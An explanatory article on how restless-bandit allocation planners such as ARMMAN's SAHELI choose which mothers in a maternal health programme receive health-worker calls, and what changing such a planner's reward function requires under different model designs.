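# Changing the goals of deployed allocation planners in public health

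## How a planner decides who gets a health worker's call

Some public health programmes use software to decide, week by week, which of the many people on their lists should get a scarce service, such as a home visit or a phone call from a health worker. This software is called an allocation planner, or planner for short. Its builders write the programme's goal into it as a reward function, a rule that sets how much each possible condition of each person counts. A charity that first wanted to keep as many patients as possible in contact may later want to favour the poorest of them, but the planner will keep maximising the old reward function until someone replaces that function. Giving a planner already in use a new objective is called re-specification. The best documented case concerns SAHELI, a planner that researchers built with the Indian maternal health charity ARMMAN.

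### ARMMAN's weekly problem

ARMMAN runs mMitra, a free programme that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Intervene*, report that the full course is 140 calls over 80 weeks, from pregnancy until a year after the birth. Each message lasts a minute or two and matches the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, according to Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, and about 22% drop out within three months. Others stay enrolled but barely listen. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40% of enrolled women do not listen past 30 seconds in half of the calls they answer.

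A live call from a health worker can help mothers listen to the programme's messages, often for simple reasons. Verma and colleagues went back to mothers a year after such a call and found 134 who remembered it. Half of them said they listened more regularly because they now knew more about the programme. Smaller numbers said the worker had corrected the delivery date on file, moved the messages to a better time of day or updated a phone number. But health workers are few, and at the time of that account ARMMAN had a budget of 1,000 live calls a week, while about 20,000 women were joining every month.

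The SAHELI team first used a model that predicted which women were most likely to drop out, so that staff could phone them, but abandoned it. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that a one-off prediction can flag far more women than the staff can phone, and that it offers no way to rank them again each week. The women most likely to drop out are also not necessarily those a call is most likely to help.

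### The restless bandit

The team used a model called the restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), so each person or unit in the model is called an arm. In this case, each arm is a mother. She is engaged (state 1) in a given week if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and disengaged (state 0) otherwise. The planner has two actions for each mother, to call or not to call. The budget is the number of mothers it can call in one week.

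How she moves between states is a matter of chance, and four transition probabilities describe it:

- p01 and p11 are her chances of being engaged next week *without* a call, if she is disengaged or engaged this week.
- a01 and a11 are the same two chances *with* a call.

"Restless" refers to p01 and p11, because mothers move in and out of engagement whether or not anyone phones them. In the classic bandit problem, arms that the planner leaves alone stay in the same state. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) recounts that a simple score for each arm then gives a provably optimal policy under discounting, but that this guarantee no longer holds when the arms are restless.

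The default reward function in the ARMMAN work is R(s) = s. The reward is 1 for each week a mother is engaged and 0 for each week she is disengaged, and every mother counts the same. The planner adds up these rewards over all mothers and all future weeks, multiplying by a discount factor b, between 0 and 1, for each week into the future. With b = 0.9, an engaged week ten weeks from now counts about 0.35 as much as an engaged week today. The planner chooses calls within the budget to maximize the expected discounted total.

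Using two states is a modelling choice. Biswas and colleagues used three for the same programme (self-motivated, persuadable and lost cause), with calls mattering most for persuadable mothers. Their planner learned about each mother while allocating calls. Mate and colleagues objected that this kind of learning needs either identical arms (here, mothers) or thousands of observations per arm, and that a mother may leave the programme within weeks. They kept two states and estimated the transition probabilities from past data.

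### Why nobody solves it exactly

Without a budget the problem would be easy, because the planner could work out the best course for each mother separately. With a budget, calling one mother leaves fewer calls for the others, so an exact solution has to consider every combination of the mothers' states. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan (2020), in *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits*, note that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of arms, which here are the mothers. If each mother can be in one of two states, ten mothers have 1,024 joint states. The 7,668 mothers in ARMMAN's pilot trial have 2 to the power of 7,668, a number with more than 2,300 digits. A cleverer exact algorithm will probably not avoid this difficulty, because the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.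 Niño-Mora points out that this holds even when the arms change state without any randomness.

In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed requiring the budget to hold only on average, rather than every week. The budget can then be replaced with a subsidy, an imaginary payment the planner receives for every mother it does *not* call. Once the subsidy is fixed, each mother can again be treated as a separate problem. If the subsidy is very low, calling her is worthwhile, and if it is very high, leaving her alone is better. Her Whittle index in her current state is the subsidy at which the two choices are equally good. The higher her index, the larger the subsidy needed to justify leaving her off the list.

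This works only if raising the subsidy never turns "don't call" back into "call", a property called indexability. If it holds, the planner computes an index for every mother, sorts the list each week and assigns calls from the top until the budget runs out.

The result is a heuristic, so it can fall short of the best possible allocation. Whittle conjectured that the shortfall per arm would shrink to zero as the number of arms and the budget grew in proportion, and Weber and Weiss later proved this under certain conditions. In Akbarzadeh and Mahajan's numerical experiments, the index policy generally performed comparably to the optimal policy and considerably better than a myopic policy, which looks only at the next step.

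### The index for a disengaged mother

With only two states, one can work out the index by hand. The starting point is the pair of value equations that Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, give for an arm with a subsidy. Write w for the weekly reward for being engaged (1 under the default reward), m for the subsidy, and V(0) and V(1) for the total discounted value of a mother who is now disengaged or engaged. Suppose for the moment that m is high enough to make "don't call" the best choice in both states. Then

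V(0) = m + b[p01 V(1) + (1 − p01) V(0)]

V(1) = w + m + b[p11 V(1) + (1 − p11) V(0)]

Subtract the first line from the second and call the difference D. The subsidy cancels, leaving D = w + b(p11 − p01)D, and so

D = w / (1 − b(p11 − p01)).

D is the total value over time of this mother being engaged now rather than disengaged, assuming nobody ever phones her. It is larger than w because engagement tends to last.

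Now take a disengaged mother and consider one call. It lifts her chance of being engaged next week from p01 to a01. The benefit arrives a week later, hence one factor of b, and is worth b(a01 − p01)D. The cost is the subsidy m that the planner gives up. The two are equal when m is

**W(0) = b(a01 − p01)w / (1 − b(p11 − p01)).**

The derivation assumed that at this subsidy an engaged mother is also better left alone, which means W(1) ≤ W(0). This simplifies to a11 − p11 ≤ a01 − p01, so a call must help a disengaged mother at least as much as it helps an engaged one. That seems a fair default for a programme whose calls exist to bring people back, though it isn't guaranteed for every mother. Where it fails, the denominator becomes 1 − b(a11 − a01).

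Take two mothers, A and B, both disengaged this week, with b = 0.9 and w = 1.

| | p01 | p11 | a01 | a11 | W(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Mother B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The sum for A is 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.46, or 0.78. For B it is 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.55, or 0.33. The condition holds for both, since a call adds only 0.1 to either woman's chances when she is already engaged. A's sum is higher, so if there is only one call to give, the planner gives it to A.

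One call to A now, with none afterwards, adds 0.78 discounted weeks of engagement, while one call to B adds 0.33. Ranking them by their chance of staying silent without a call would produce a tie, because each has a one in ten chance of coming back unaided. A ranks higher mostly because a call is twice as likely to cause her return as B's, and a little because she stays longer once she is back.

The order can change from week to week. When the condition holds, the same method gives an engaged mother the index W(1) = b(a11 − p11)w / (1 − b(a11 − a01)). This is 0.12 for A and 0.14 for B. So if A starts listening again and B does not, B moves ahead of A.

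Looking beyond next week can matter much more than it does for these two. Mate and colleagues simulated a population that mixed mothers who sometimes miss messages but return on their own with mothers who may never return once they go silent. A myopic planner did worse there than one that picked names at random, while the Whittle policy still performed well. The second type, which they defined as having p01 below 0.2, made up 48% of the women in the pilot trial.

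### The pilot trial

A newly enrolled woman has no listening history, so her four probabilities have to be estimated from other people's data. For the pilot, Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their engagement changed without calls, then pooled the data within each cluster to estimate the effect of a call. A separate model assigned each new mother to a cluster using her registration details, such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy. With 40 clusters and two states, the planner had to compute only 80 indices, which it could then look up to rank the mothers each week.

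The trial began on 26 April 2021 and ran for seven weeks with 23,003 mothers randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the planner chose about 225 women a week for staff to call. In another, staff called the same number of women in order of enrolment date, a round-robin scheme that charities often use. ARMMAN initiated no calls to the third group, though any mother could still request one. The staff who made the calls did not know which group a woman belonged to.

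For each week, the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were engaged than at the start, then added up the weekly counts. A "drop" is therefore one week of lost engagement, and a mother who is disengaged for three weeks can account for three drops. The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The planner's group had 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044), while round-robin calling prevented only 101, or 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.740). The planner's group had 28% fewer drops than the round-robin group (p = 0.098), which Mate and colleagues call significant at the 10% level, though it is not significant at the customary 5% level.

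The gain was modest in absolute terms, with some 1,575 calls saving 622 weeks of engagement, or about 0.4 of a week per call within the trial. The contrast with round-robin is more interesting because both groups got the same number of calls. In the first week, all of the planner's calls went to disengaged mothers, compared with 64% under round-robin. By week seven, 31% of the mothers the planner had chosen in week one were listening again, compared with 14% of the disengaged mothers whom staff had called under round-robin. The planner had drawn its first week's list from four clusters, mostly ones where a call had a good chance of working.

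The standard test behind those p-values assumes that participants are independent, but under a fixed budget, whether one woman gets a call depends on everyone else's index. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) shows that such tests are then not guaranteed to be valid. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) introduces a less noisy estimator, which in effect swaps participants between groups wherever the swap would have changed nobody's treatment. In the paper's experiments, it cut the error by up to about 70% compared with existing estimators, which gives an idea of how noisy the usual estimate from a single trial can be.

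The bigger worry is that the planner did worse in repeat trials. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, report that it did not prevent a significant number of drops in either of two follow-ups, one with 44,000 mothers in January 2022 and one with 15,000 in May 2022. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, the pilot's approach of predicting first and computing indices afterwards cut drops by 10%. A version built with decision-focused learning, which trains the predictions to improve the final allocation, cut them by 31%. Boehmer and colleagues re-analysed that trial and could not establish an average benefit across everyone the predict-first version had selected. After adjusting for the mothers' characteristics, they did find an average benefit among the women called in the early weeks. Well-chosen calls seem to help some mothers, and the pilot's 32% reduction seems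 to have been lucky.

### SAHELI in use

ARMMAN put the system, called SAHELI, into regular use in April 2022, between the two disappointing follow-ups. The name stands for System for Allocating Healthcare-resources Efficiently given Limited Interventions, and is also Hindi for a female friend. Each week SAHELI produced a list of names, which a phone app divided among the health workers, who still decided what to say on the call.

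The deployed version used 20 clusters instead of the pilot's 40. The team also raised the minimum wait between calls to the same woman to 12 weeks, because early tests had shown that a first call brought back about 30% of disengaged mothers but a repeat call three weeks later only 20%. In a cohort of 5,000 mothers whom Verma and colleagues followed for three months, the SAHELI group had 30.5% fewer drops than a matched group that got no live calls. This figure therefore combines the effect of phoning people with the effect of choosing them well.

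The system had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Its objective was listening, and *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that researchers had until then always judged it by listening too, which does not show whether listening improves health. *Decisions and Deployment* includes a telephone survey in which mothers whom the planner had selected for a call scored higher than comparable mothers without one on still taking calcium pills after the birth (0.31 against 0.24, p = 0.041) and on knowing their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). The difference for iron pills was weaker (p = 0.098). This evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey covered a range of health topics and these are the questions that showed a gain.

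ARMMAN also wanted the calls to favour mothers with less money and less schooling, but the reward function, R(s) = s, has no term for income or education. Verma and colleagues later found that the calls did favour these mothers. Women with little or no formal education made up 5.5% of those called and 2.8% of those enrolled, and households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those called and around 30% of those enrolled. This pattern resulted from the estimated transition probabilities, and different data could have reversed it.

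## Where the goal sits inside the planner, and what a change forces to be redone

To keep calls favouring poorer mothers, ARMMAN could have changed the reward function so that an engaged week counted for more when the mother was poor. How much work that takes depends on the planner's design. A planner that predicts first and then computes indices uses the reward function only in the second step. With decision-focused learning, the reward function has also shaped the predictions. A policy network goes directly from a mother's details to a decision, and the old reward function has shaped the whole network.

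### Predicting first, computing indices afterwards

The pilot trial used this design. Its prediction model learns from records of who was listening, who got a call and who was listening a week later. The neural-network version that ARMMAN tested later is trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model until its transition probabilities make those records as likely as possible. If mothers with a certain profile who had stopped listening often started again after a call, the estimate of a01 for that profile goes up, however much or little the programme wants those mothers to listen.

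The reward function isn't used to train the prediction model, so the model can be kept when the goal changes. Engineers put the new reward into the index formula, recompute the indices and sort the list again. The deployed SAHELI, with its 20 clusters, would need 40 indices recomputed, or 80 if poor mothers were weighted differently from everyone else.

With two states, only the gap between R(0) and R(1) affects the planner's choices, because raising both by the same amount adds the same sum to the reward every week, whatever the planner does. That gap is the w in the index formula. Any goal that concerns only whether each mother is engaged this week can therefore be expressed as one weight per mother.

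### What a weight or a bonus does to an index

The effect of a new weight follows from the value equations, and the proof works for any number of states. Write E0[V] for the expected value of next week's state if nobody calls the mother, and E1[V] for the same thing if somebody does. In state s, with subsidy m, the two options are worth

No call: m + R(s) + b E0[V]

Call: R(s) + b E1[V]

V(s) is the larger of the two, and the Whittle index is the m that makes them equal.

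Multiplying a mother's reward by a positive number w multiplies her index by w (the scaling rule). If we multiply R and m by w and replace V with wV, every term in both lines is multiplied by w. The larger option is still the larger, so wV solves the new equations. Two options that were equal at subsidy m are therefore equal at wm.

**Paying a bonus c whenever she gets a call adds exactly c to her index.** The bonus adds c to the "call" line, and raising the subsidy from m to m + c adds c to the "no call" line too. The planner then receives an extra c every week whatever it does, which raises every value by c / (1 − b) without changing how any options compare. Two options that were equal at subsidy m are therefore equal at m + c once the bonus is added. The standard model already allows such a bonus, because in Niño-Mora's formulation the reward may depend on the action as well as the state.

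For mothers A and B, both silent and competing for one call, the rules give these results.

| Change to B's reward | Index of A | Index of B | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.33 | A |
| Weight doubled | 0.78 | 0.65 | A |
| Weight tripled | 0.78 | 0.98 | B |
| Bonus of 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 | B |

Doubling B's weight changes nothing. The order flips at a weight of about 2.4, and increasing the weight further has no effect. Allocations change in jumps as weights change, so a weight of 2 doesn't mean twice as many calls.

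To get onto a real list, a mother needs a higher index than the last mother who gets a call. If thousands of mothers had different indices, the list would change gradually as the weight changed. But SAHELI gave the same index to everyone in the same cluster and state, so whole blocks of women could join or leave the list together. A manager who tries a weight of 1.5 and then 2 might see no change in the list and conclude that the setting is broken.

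The weight and the bonus both put B first here, but they can have very different effects on other mothers. If a call does nothing for a woman, her index is zero under any weight. A bonus of 0.46 raises it to 0.46, ahead of a silent mother like B at the default weight. Because the bonus rewards the call itself, it makes sense if the programme believes everyone in a group deserves contact, but it wastes calls if the programme only wants that group to listen more.

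The bonus also has to apply in every state. If the programme adds it only for calls to silent mothers, solving the two-state equations again shows that an engaged mother's index shrinks by the factor 1 − c/w, as long as it stays below her index when silent. Her lapsing now reduces the planner's total reward by less, because calls to her while she is silent can add the bonus.

### Decision-focused learning

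A model with limited data will be wrong about somebody. Decision-focused learning tries to put the errors where they do least harm to the call list. Training starts from the model's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside it, and follows their effect through to the end. The parameters determine the transition probabilities P, these determine the Whittle indices W, and the indices determine the policy π, meaning each mother's chance of a call. The last stage is Eval, an estimate of the total reward the policy would earn. Wang and colleagues connect the stages with the chain rule of calculus:

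dEval/dθ = dEval/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dP × dP/dθ

Each factor measures how much a small change at one stage changes the next. Training repeatedly adjusts θ slightly in the direction that raises Eval.

Two of the factors, dπ/dW and dW/dP, needed new work. A small change in an index usually leaves an ordinary call list unchanged, so dπ/dW is zero almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues replaced the list's sharp cut-off with a soft one, so that a mother's chance of a call rises gradually with her index. For dW/dP, they showed that the index solves a set of linear equations, which a computer can differentiate. Eval comes from past records, with more weight given to weeks when staff happened to act as the new policy would have.

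The reward function enters this chain twice, in the linear equations for the index and in Eval, which is a sum of rewards. The trained θ therefore depends on the reward function used in training, and putting a different R(s) into the index formula afterwards does not remove that dependence.

The reason to accept this is a trial of 9,000 mothers in which decision-focused learning cut drops by 31% and predicting first cut them by 10%. *Case Study*, by Verma, Mate and colleagues, describes three groups of 3,000. One got calls chosen by a decision-focused model, another got calls chosen by a two-stage model (their name for the predict-first design), and the third got no calls. Both models had the same structure and learned from the same records of 19,000 earlier mothers, so only the training method differed. Each treated group received 300 calls a week for six weeks, and the researchers followed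 everyone for four more weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 drops. The decision-focused group had 560 fewer (p = 0.024), and the two-stage group had 181 fewer (p = 0.48).

Those p-values compare each group with the mothers who got no calls. The trial report does not directly compare the two models on drops. The estimated effects were 0.19 and 0.06 drops per mother, and their p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.085 for each. If a direct comparison were about as noisy, the difference would not be statistically significant. The best estimate is still that better training tripled the benefit of the same number of calls, and a change of goal could lose that gain.

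In the trial, the decision-focused model predicted less accurately across all mothers, with an average error of 0.31 in its transition probabilities against 0.25 for the two-stage model. Its error was slightly lower than the two-stage model's (0.35 against 0.37) among the mothers most worth calling, whom the researchers identified afterwards from how everyone had behaved. Those mothers made up 41% of its picks, compared with 22% of the two-stage model's. But they were the most worth calling under the default reward. If the programme starts to favour poor mothers, some women will become candidates for a call even though predicting their behaviour accurately did not improve the model's score in training.

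Decision-focused training may also get the size of the indices wrong, because under the default reward A has to rank above B, but by how much hardly matters. Suppose a decision-focused model put B at 0.10 instead of 0.33. A would still get the call, so training would do little to correct the error, but the weight B needs to overtake A would rise from 2.4 to 7.8. In the trial, the decision-focused indices formed two clusters, while the two-stage indices formed one. Verma and colleagues interpret the split as the model learning a boundary between mothers to call and mothers not to call. Because of the gap between the clusters, a modest weight may well have no effect, while a slightly larger one may change the ranking of many mothers.

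Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, directly tested what happens when a decision-focused model gets a new reward. Their models treat one patient at a time, with no budget to share, so the results apply to ARMMAN only by analogy. In their simplest example, an agent moves across a plane. Its true step length is 1.5 in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model may use only one number for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so the decision-focused model settles near 1.5 and is badly wrong about the second. A maximum-likelihood model settles on the average, 3.25. Once the reward also depends on the second direction, the decision-focused model's results get much worse, and the maximum-likelihood model tends to hold up better.

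More realistic tests gave similar results. In a chemotherapy simulator, the training reward put most of the weight on shrinking the tumour and the rest on limiting side effects. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the decision-focused model's plans reduced tumour diameter by about 20%, compared with about 35% for a variant trained for a range of weights. Several decision-focused models that did equally well under the training reward also differed widely under other rewards, so a model's performance on the old goal doesn't show how well it will do on a new one.

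The researchers used real intensive-care records to train models for blood pressure and kidney function, then shifted the goal's weight towards oxygen levels and consciousness. The decision-focused model's estimated performance dropped significantly. The maximum-likelihood model was less sensitive to the change, but its performance was low throughout. ARMMAN would face a similar choice between a strong model tied to one goal and a weaker one that adapts more easily.

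Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a decision-focused model can fall short of the best possible value. Under the training reward, the limit shrinks as the model improves. Under any other reward it is a constant, b × r / (1 − b)², where b is the discount factor and r is the largest weekly reward. With b = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit is 90, although the total discounted reward can never exceed 10. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee under a new reward, though the model may still do well. The variant trained for a range of weights has a better guarantee, but it needs that range in advance.

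### A policy network

Reinforcement learning can skip the transition probabilities and the indices. Zhao, Behari and colleagues (2023) built one such planner, PreFeRMAB, in *Towards a Pretrained Model for Restless Bandits via Multi-arm Generalization*. For each person, its policy network takes the current state, personal details and a penalty for each action, and chooses an action. A second network sets the penalty, which plays the role of Whittle's subsidy and reduces demand on the limited budget. A third, the critic, estimates long-run reward. During training, the policy acts in a simulator, and actions that earn more than the critic's estimate become more likely.

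This design does not need indexability, and it can handle continuous states, such as the share of doses a patient takes. It also works without further training for people who were not in its training data, which suits a programme that enrols new people every week.

Changing the goal is difficult because there is no single place to put the new reward. The policy network, the price network and the critic have all learned from the old one, as has a component that uses reward data to decide how to simplify raw measurements into states. PreFeRMAB can work without further training for new people, but not for new rewards. The simulator can be kept because it describes how people behave, and engineers can train another policy in it.

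*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) points out that a proposed reward has to be judged by the policy it produces. The Decision-Language Model, which uses a language model to propose rewards, therefore has to train a policy for each candidate, and this makes comparing goals slow.

### Goals that no weight can express

The standard version of each of these designs adds up a separate reward for each person, based on that person's current state. Some reasonable goals do not fit this form, and for those even the predict-first planner needs more than new indices.

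If ARMMAN changed the goal to maximising the number of mothers taking calcium pills, reweighting the planner's states would not be enough, because they record only listening. The planner would need states for pill-taking and data on how these change with and without a call. Such data are expensive to collect. Verma and colleagues report that interviewers phoned 3,024 women for the health survey that followed SAHELI's calls and completed 1,554 interviews. The survey gave only one answer per mother, about three months after her due date, whereas transition probabilities describe changes from one week to the next.

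**A memory of past weeks.** A programme might want no mother to go silent for three weeks running. The two-state model does not distinguish a mother who fell silent yesterday from one who has been silent since March. Splitting "silent" into one week, two weeks, and three or more fixes this. It gives four states and eight transition probabilities per mother instead of four, though the existing listening records are enough to estimate them. Wang and colleagues do something similar, with states that also track time, for programmes that see a person's state only when they help that person. But more states require more computation. In their method, the computation per training step grows roughly as the number of states to the power 3.4, so doubling the states multiplies it by about ten.

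A fixed weight cannot guarantee a group a minimum share of calls. Suppose ARMMAN promises half of its calls to B's group and triples the group's weight. When A and B are both silent, B gets the call. But when B is listening and A is silent, B's index is 3 × 0.14 = 0.42, which is lower than A's, so A gets the call. The group's share therefore depends on who is silent that week. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, arguing that earlier index methods either ignore fairness or "incentivize fairness without guaranteeing it".

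A guarantee needs a constraint, a condition the planner must meet even if that lowers the reward. Herlihy and colleagues' method keeps every person's chance of help above a fixed minimum. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) describes other constraints, including one that requires helping everyone at least once in every fixed period. A planner with constraints can sometimes still use an index. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) derives one that meets a separate service requirement for each user and becomes optimal as the system grows, though its tests were on scheduling in communication networks.

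Adding a constraint to a decision-focused planner changes how it must be trained. In *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had to learn the transition probabilities and each group's share of the budget together, so they built a new training pipeline. They report much better equity with little loss of total reward.

Some goals depend on several people together. A programme might want at least one engaged mother in every village, so that advice can spread. Once a village has one, engaging a second adds nothing towards that goal, so each woman's reward depends on the other women's states. The same problem arises if the goal is for the call list to resemble the enrolled population. In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja measure the overall difference between the list and the population,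 and penalise it when they optimise the indices.

These goals need a reward that does not split into one term per person, so the planner has to consider people in combination. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops such a planner for a related case, in which people influence their neighbours. The planner builds the list one person at a time, each time adding whoever contributes most given those already on it. On simulated networks, it beat the ordinary Whittle policy. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) suggests that for shared resources or network effects, an institution may be better off with a different kind of model, such as a queueing model or a simulation.

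### When people change and the goal does not

A planner can also start calling the wrong women because their behaviour has changed. Suppose calls become less effective for A, so her a01 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Her index drops from 0.78 to 0.20, and B moves ahead of her. The list is the same as when B's weight tripled, but here the reward function is still right and the transition probabilities are out of date.

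Hung, Hsieh and Wang (2025), in *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee*, address this second problem. Their method estimates each arm's transition probabilities using only a moving window of recent rounds. It then assumes the most favourable values within the margin of error, which leads it to try actions with little data. They prove that, if total drift is limited, the cumulative shortfall (under their relaxed definition) grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They assume that the rewards are known and never change.

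Such a method can't detect a new goal. Listening records can show that A has stopped responding to calls, but not whether ARMMAN now cares more about B, so someone has to put that into the planner.

A new goal can, however, expose gaps in the planner's data on behaviour. Estimating the effect of a call requires records of mothers who received one, and Verma, Mate and colleagues say that a shortage of such records hurt their two-stage model. A planner also concentrates its calls, as the pilot's did on a handful of clusters. The programme may well have seldom phoned the women a new goal favours, so its estimates of their a01 and a11 would be partly guesswork. It would make sense to re-estimate both once the new calls have produced some data.

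### What "without retraining from scratch" can mean

If the new goal for a predict-first planner can be expressed as a weight or a bonus, the programme doesn't have to retrain any model and can send out the new list the following week. If the goal depends on past events, the programme has to refit the prediction model, but it can do so with records it already has.

With decision-focused learning, there are two ways to avoid starting over. The programme can keep the old model and recompute the indices, which is just as quick but gives up an unknown part of the improvement from 10% to 31%. Or it can resume training from the old parameters with the new reward in both places in the chain. Engineers can rescore the same listening records under the new reward. The computation is also manageable, because the amount needed for each step in Wang and colleagues' method grows only in proportion to the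 number of mothers, whereas the earlier methods they compared it with failed at 30. It is less clear whether the old parameters are a good starting point, since they are already tuned to the old goal. That is a reason to keep a maximum-likelihood model in reserve, even though the one in the trial did not produce a statistically significant benefit.

Changing the goal of a policy network means fine-tuning it, which is continuing to train the existing network instead of starting from scratch. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning PreFeRMAB in a healthcare setting took less than 12.5% of the samples needed to train an earlier model. But they were adapting it to a particular population, not to a new reward, and retraining a network away from its old goal could take considerably more samples.

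## What kinds of priority change occur in public health

A change in priorities affects one or more of five parts of a planner: the weights in its reward function, its states, its constraints, its budget and its transition probabilities. If a manager wants poor mothers to count for more, the planner needs only a new weight, which a predict-first planner can adopt within a week. Other changes require more than a new weight. A programme may expand into a district where nobody has estimated how people respond to calls, lose part of its staff, or decide that taking calcium pills matters more than listening to messages.

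Many changes of priority in public health have been documented, but few involve a planner of this kind. In the vaccine and funding cases below, committees and officials ranked groups or services by hand. These cases show what changes a planner in the same programme would have had to handle, and how quickly.

### Some mothers count for more

In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), ARMMAN's staff said the planner was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of pregnancy complications. The default reward does not account for the fact that it matters less whether a lower-risk mother listens, because she usually has other resources and people to turn to.

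ARMMAN scores each mother's risk from 0 to 3. She gets one point for education below a set level, one for income below a set level, and one if she doesn't own the phone she uses. ARMMAN chose the cut-offs and had found that the score correlates strongly with later health outcomes, though Jain and colleagues give no figure for the correlation.

In ten weeks of calls from 2021, when the planner had 71 calls a week for 2,127 eligible mothers, a large share of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. This is compatible with the finding that SAHELI's calls favoured women with less money and schooling. A planner can give poor women a disproportionate share of calls and still make many of its calls to low-risk women, if there are enough of them on the list.

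To act on the complaint, ARMMAN would have to give each risk score its own weight. It could also change the list while keeping the same weights by raising the income cut-off, which would move some mothers from a score of 1 to a score of 2.

As far as the published accounts show, the staff's complaint never changed the deployed planner. Jain and colleagues tested new rewards on past data and in simulation, and wrote that more work remained before deployment. When Verma and colleagues described the whole project after it had ended, they still gave the default reward function.

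### The programme moves somewhere new

Jain and colleagues expect the managers who oversee the calls to have different priorities in different Indian states, because local advocacy and cultural norms affect how well mobile health programmes work. This is a forecast, because their data came from Mumbai. mMitra enrols women in Mumbai, Palghar, Pune and Nashik, all in the state of Maharashtra.

Even if the goal stays the same, moving a planner to a new region can make its transition probabilities inaccurate. A woman of the same age, income and education as SAHELI's earlier mothers may respond differently to a call in a region with another language or worse phone coverage, and the planner at first has no records of calls there to learn from. A move abroad can require what is really a new system. Verma and colleagues mention later work in Uganda that used restless bandits to plan vital-sign monitoring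 in maternal care. That planner needs different states and allocates a different resource.

Priorities can also change with place. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a roadmap that ranked groups for vaccination. The July 2021 version (WHO, 2021) had separate rankings for countries with widespread transmission, countries with scattered cases or clusters, and countries with no cases. When there was vaccine for at most 10% of the population, a country with scattered cases would start with older adults and the health workers most at risk. A country with no cases would also include border staff and essential travellers in this first stage, because its main danger was imported infection. Crews of cargo ships and planes were in the first stage in countries with no cases, but in the second stage in countries with scattered cases.

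A country could therefore switch rankings without anybody changing their mind about what mattered. WHO deliberately made it slower to move down a level of transmission than to move up. A country could report a move up in any weekly update, but had to observe 28 days of lower transmission before confirming a move down. A planner that switches reward functions with the state of an epidemic could use a similar rule, so that a brief lull doesn't change everyone's priority.

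### From listening to behaviour

ARMMAN runs mMitra to make mothers and babies healthier, and SAHELI maximised listening as a proxy for their health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the calls also changed what mothers knew and did. The researchers randomly split 34,453 women who had enrolled between October and December 2023 into two groups. In one group, health workers phoned the women whom a decision-focused planner selected. In the other, the planner selected women in the same way but nobody phoned them, which gave the researchers a comparable set of women.

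From June to October 2024, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to surveyed those who had given birth after the calls, completing the 1,554 interviews mentioned earlier. The three results that the researchers highlight come from the first two of three enrolment cohorts:

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills after the birth? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
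| Still taking iron pills after the birth? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| What was the baby's birth weight? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

Calcium and birth weight meet the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Dasgupta and colleagues also report iron as significant, but it does not meet that threshold.

Even the two results that pass are open to doubt. The researchers compared 22 scores, and neither result has a p-value below 0.0023, the threshold under a strict correction for that many comparisons. They found no significant difference in the third cohort, which they attribute to those women already listening more. Among the women selected for a health worker's call, the researchers kept only those who answered (3,469 of 4,495), but the comparison group had no such call to answer. Women who answer such calls may look after themselves better anyway. Everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey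 call, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

An effect on pill-taking after the birth is still plausible. About 84% of women in both groups had taken the recommended amount of calcium during pregnancy, which left little room for improvement, but after the birth most had stopped. The trial gives ARMMAN a decent reason to care about behaviour directly.

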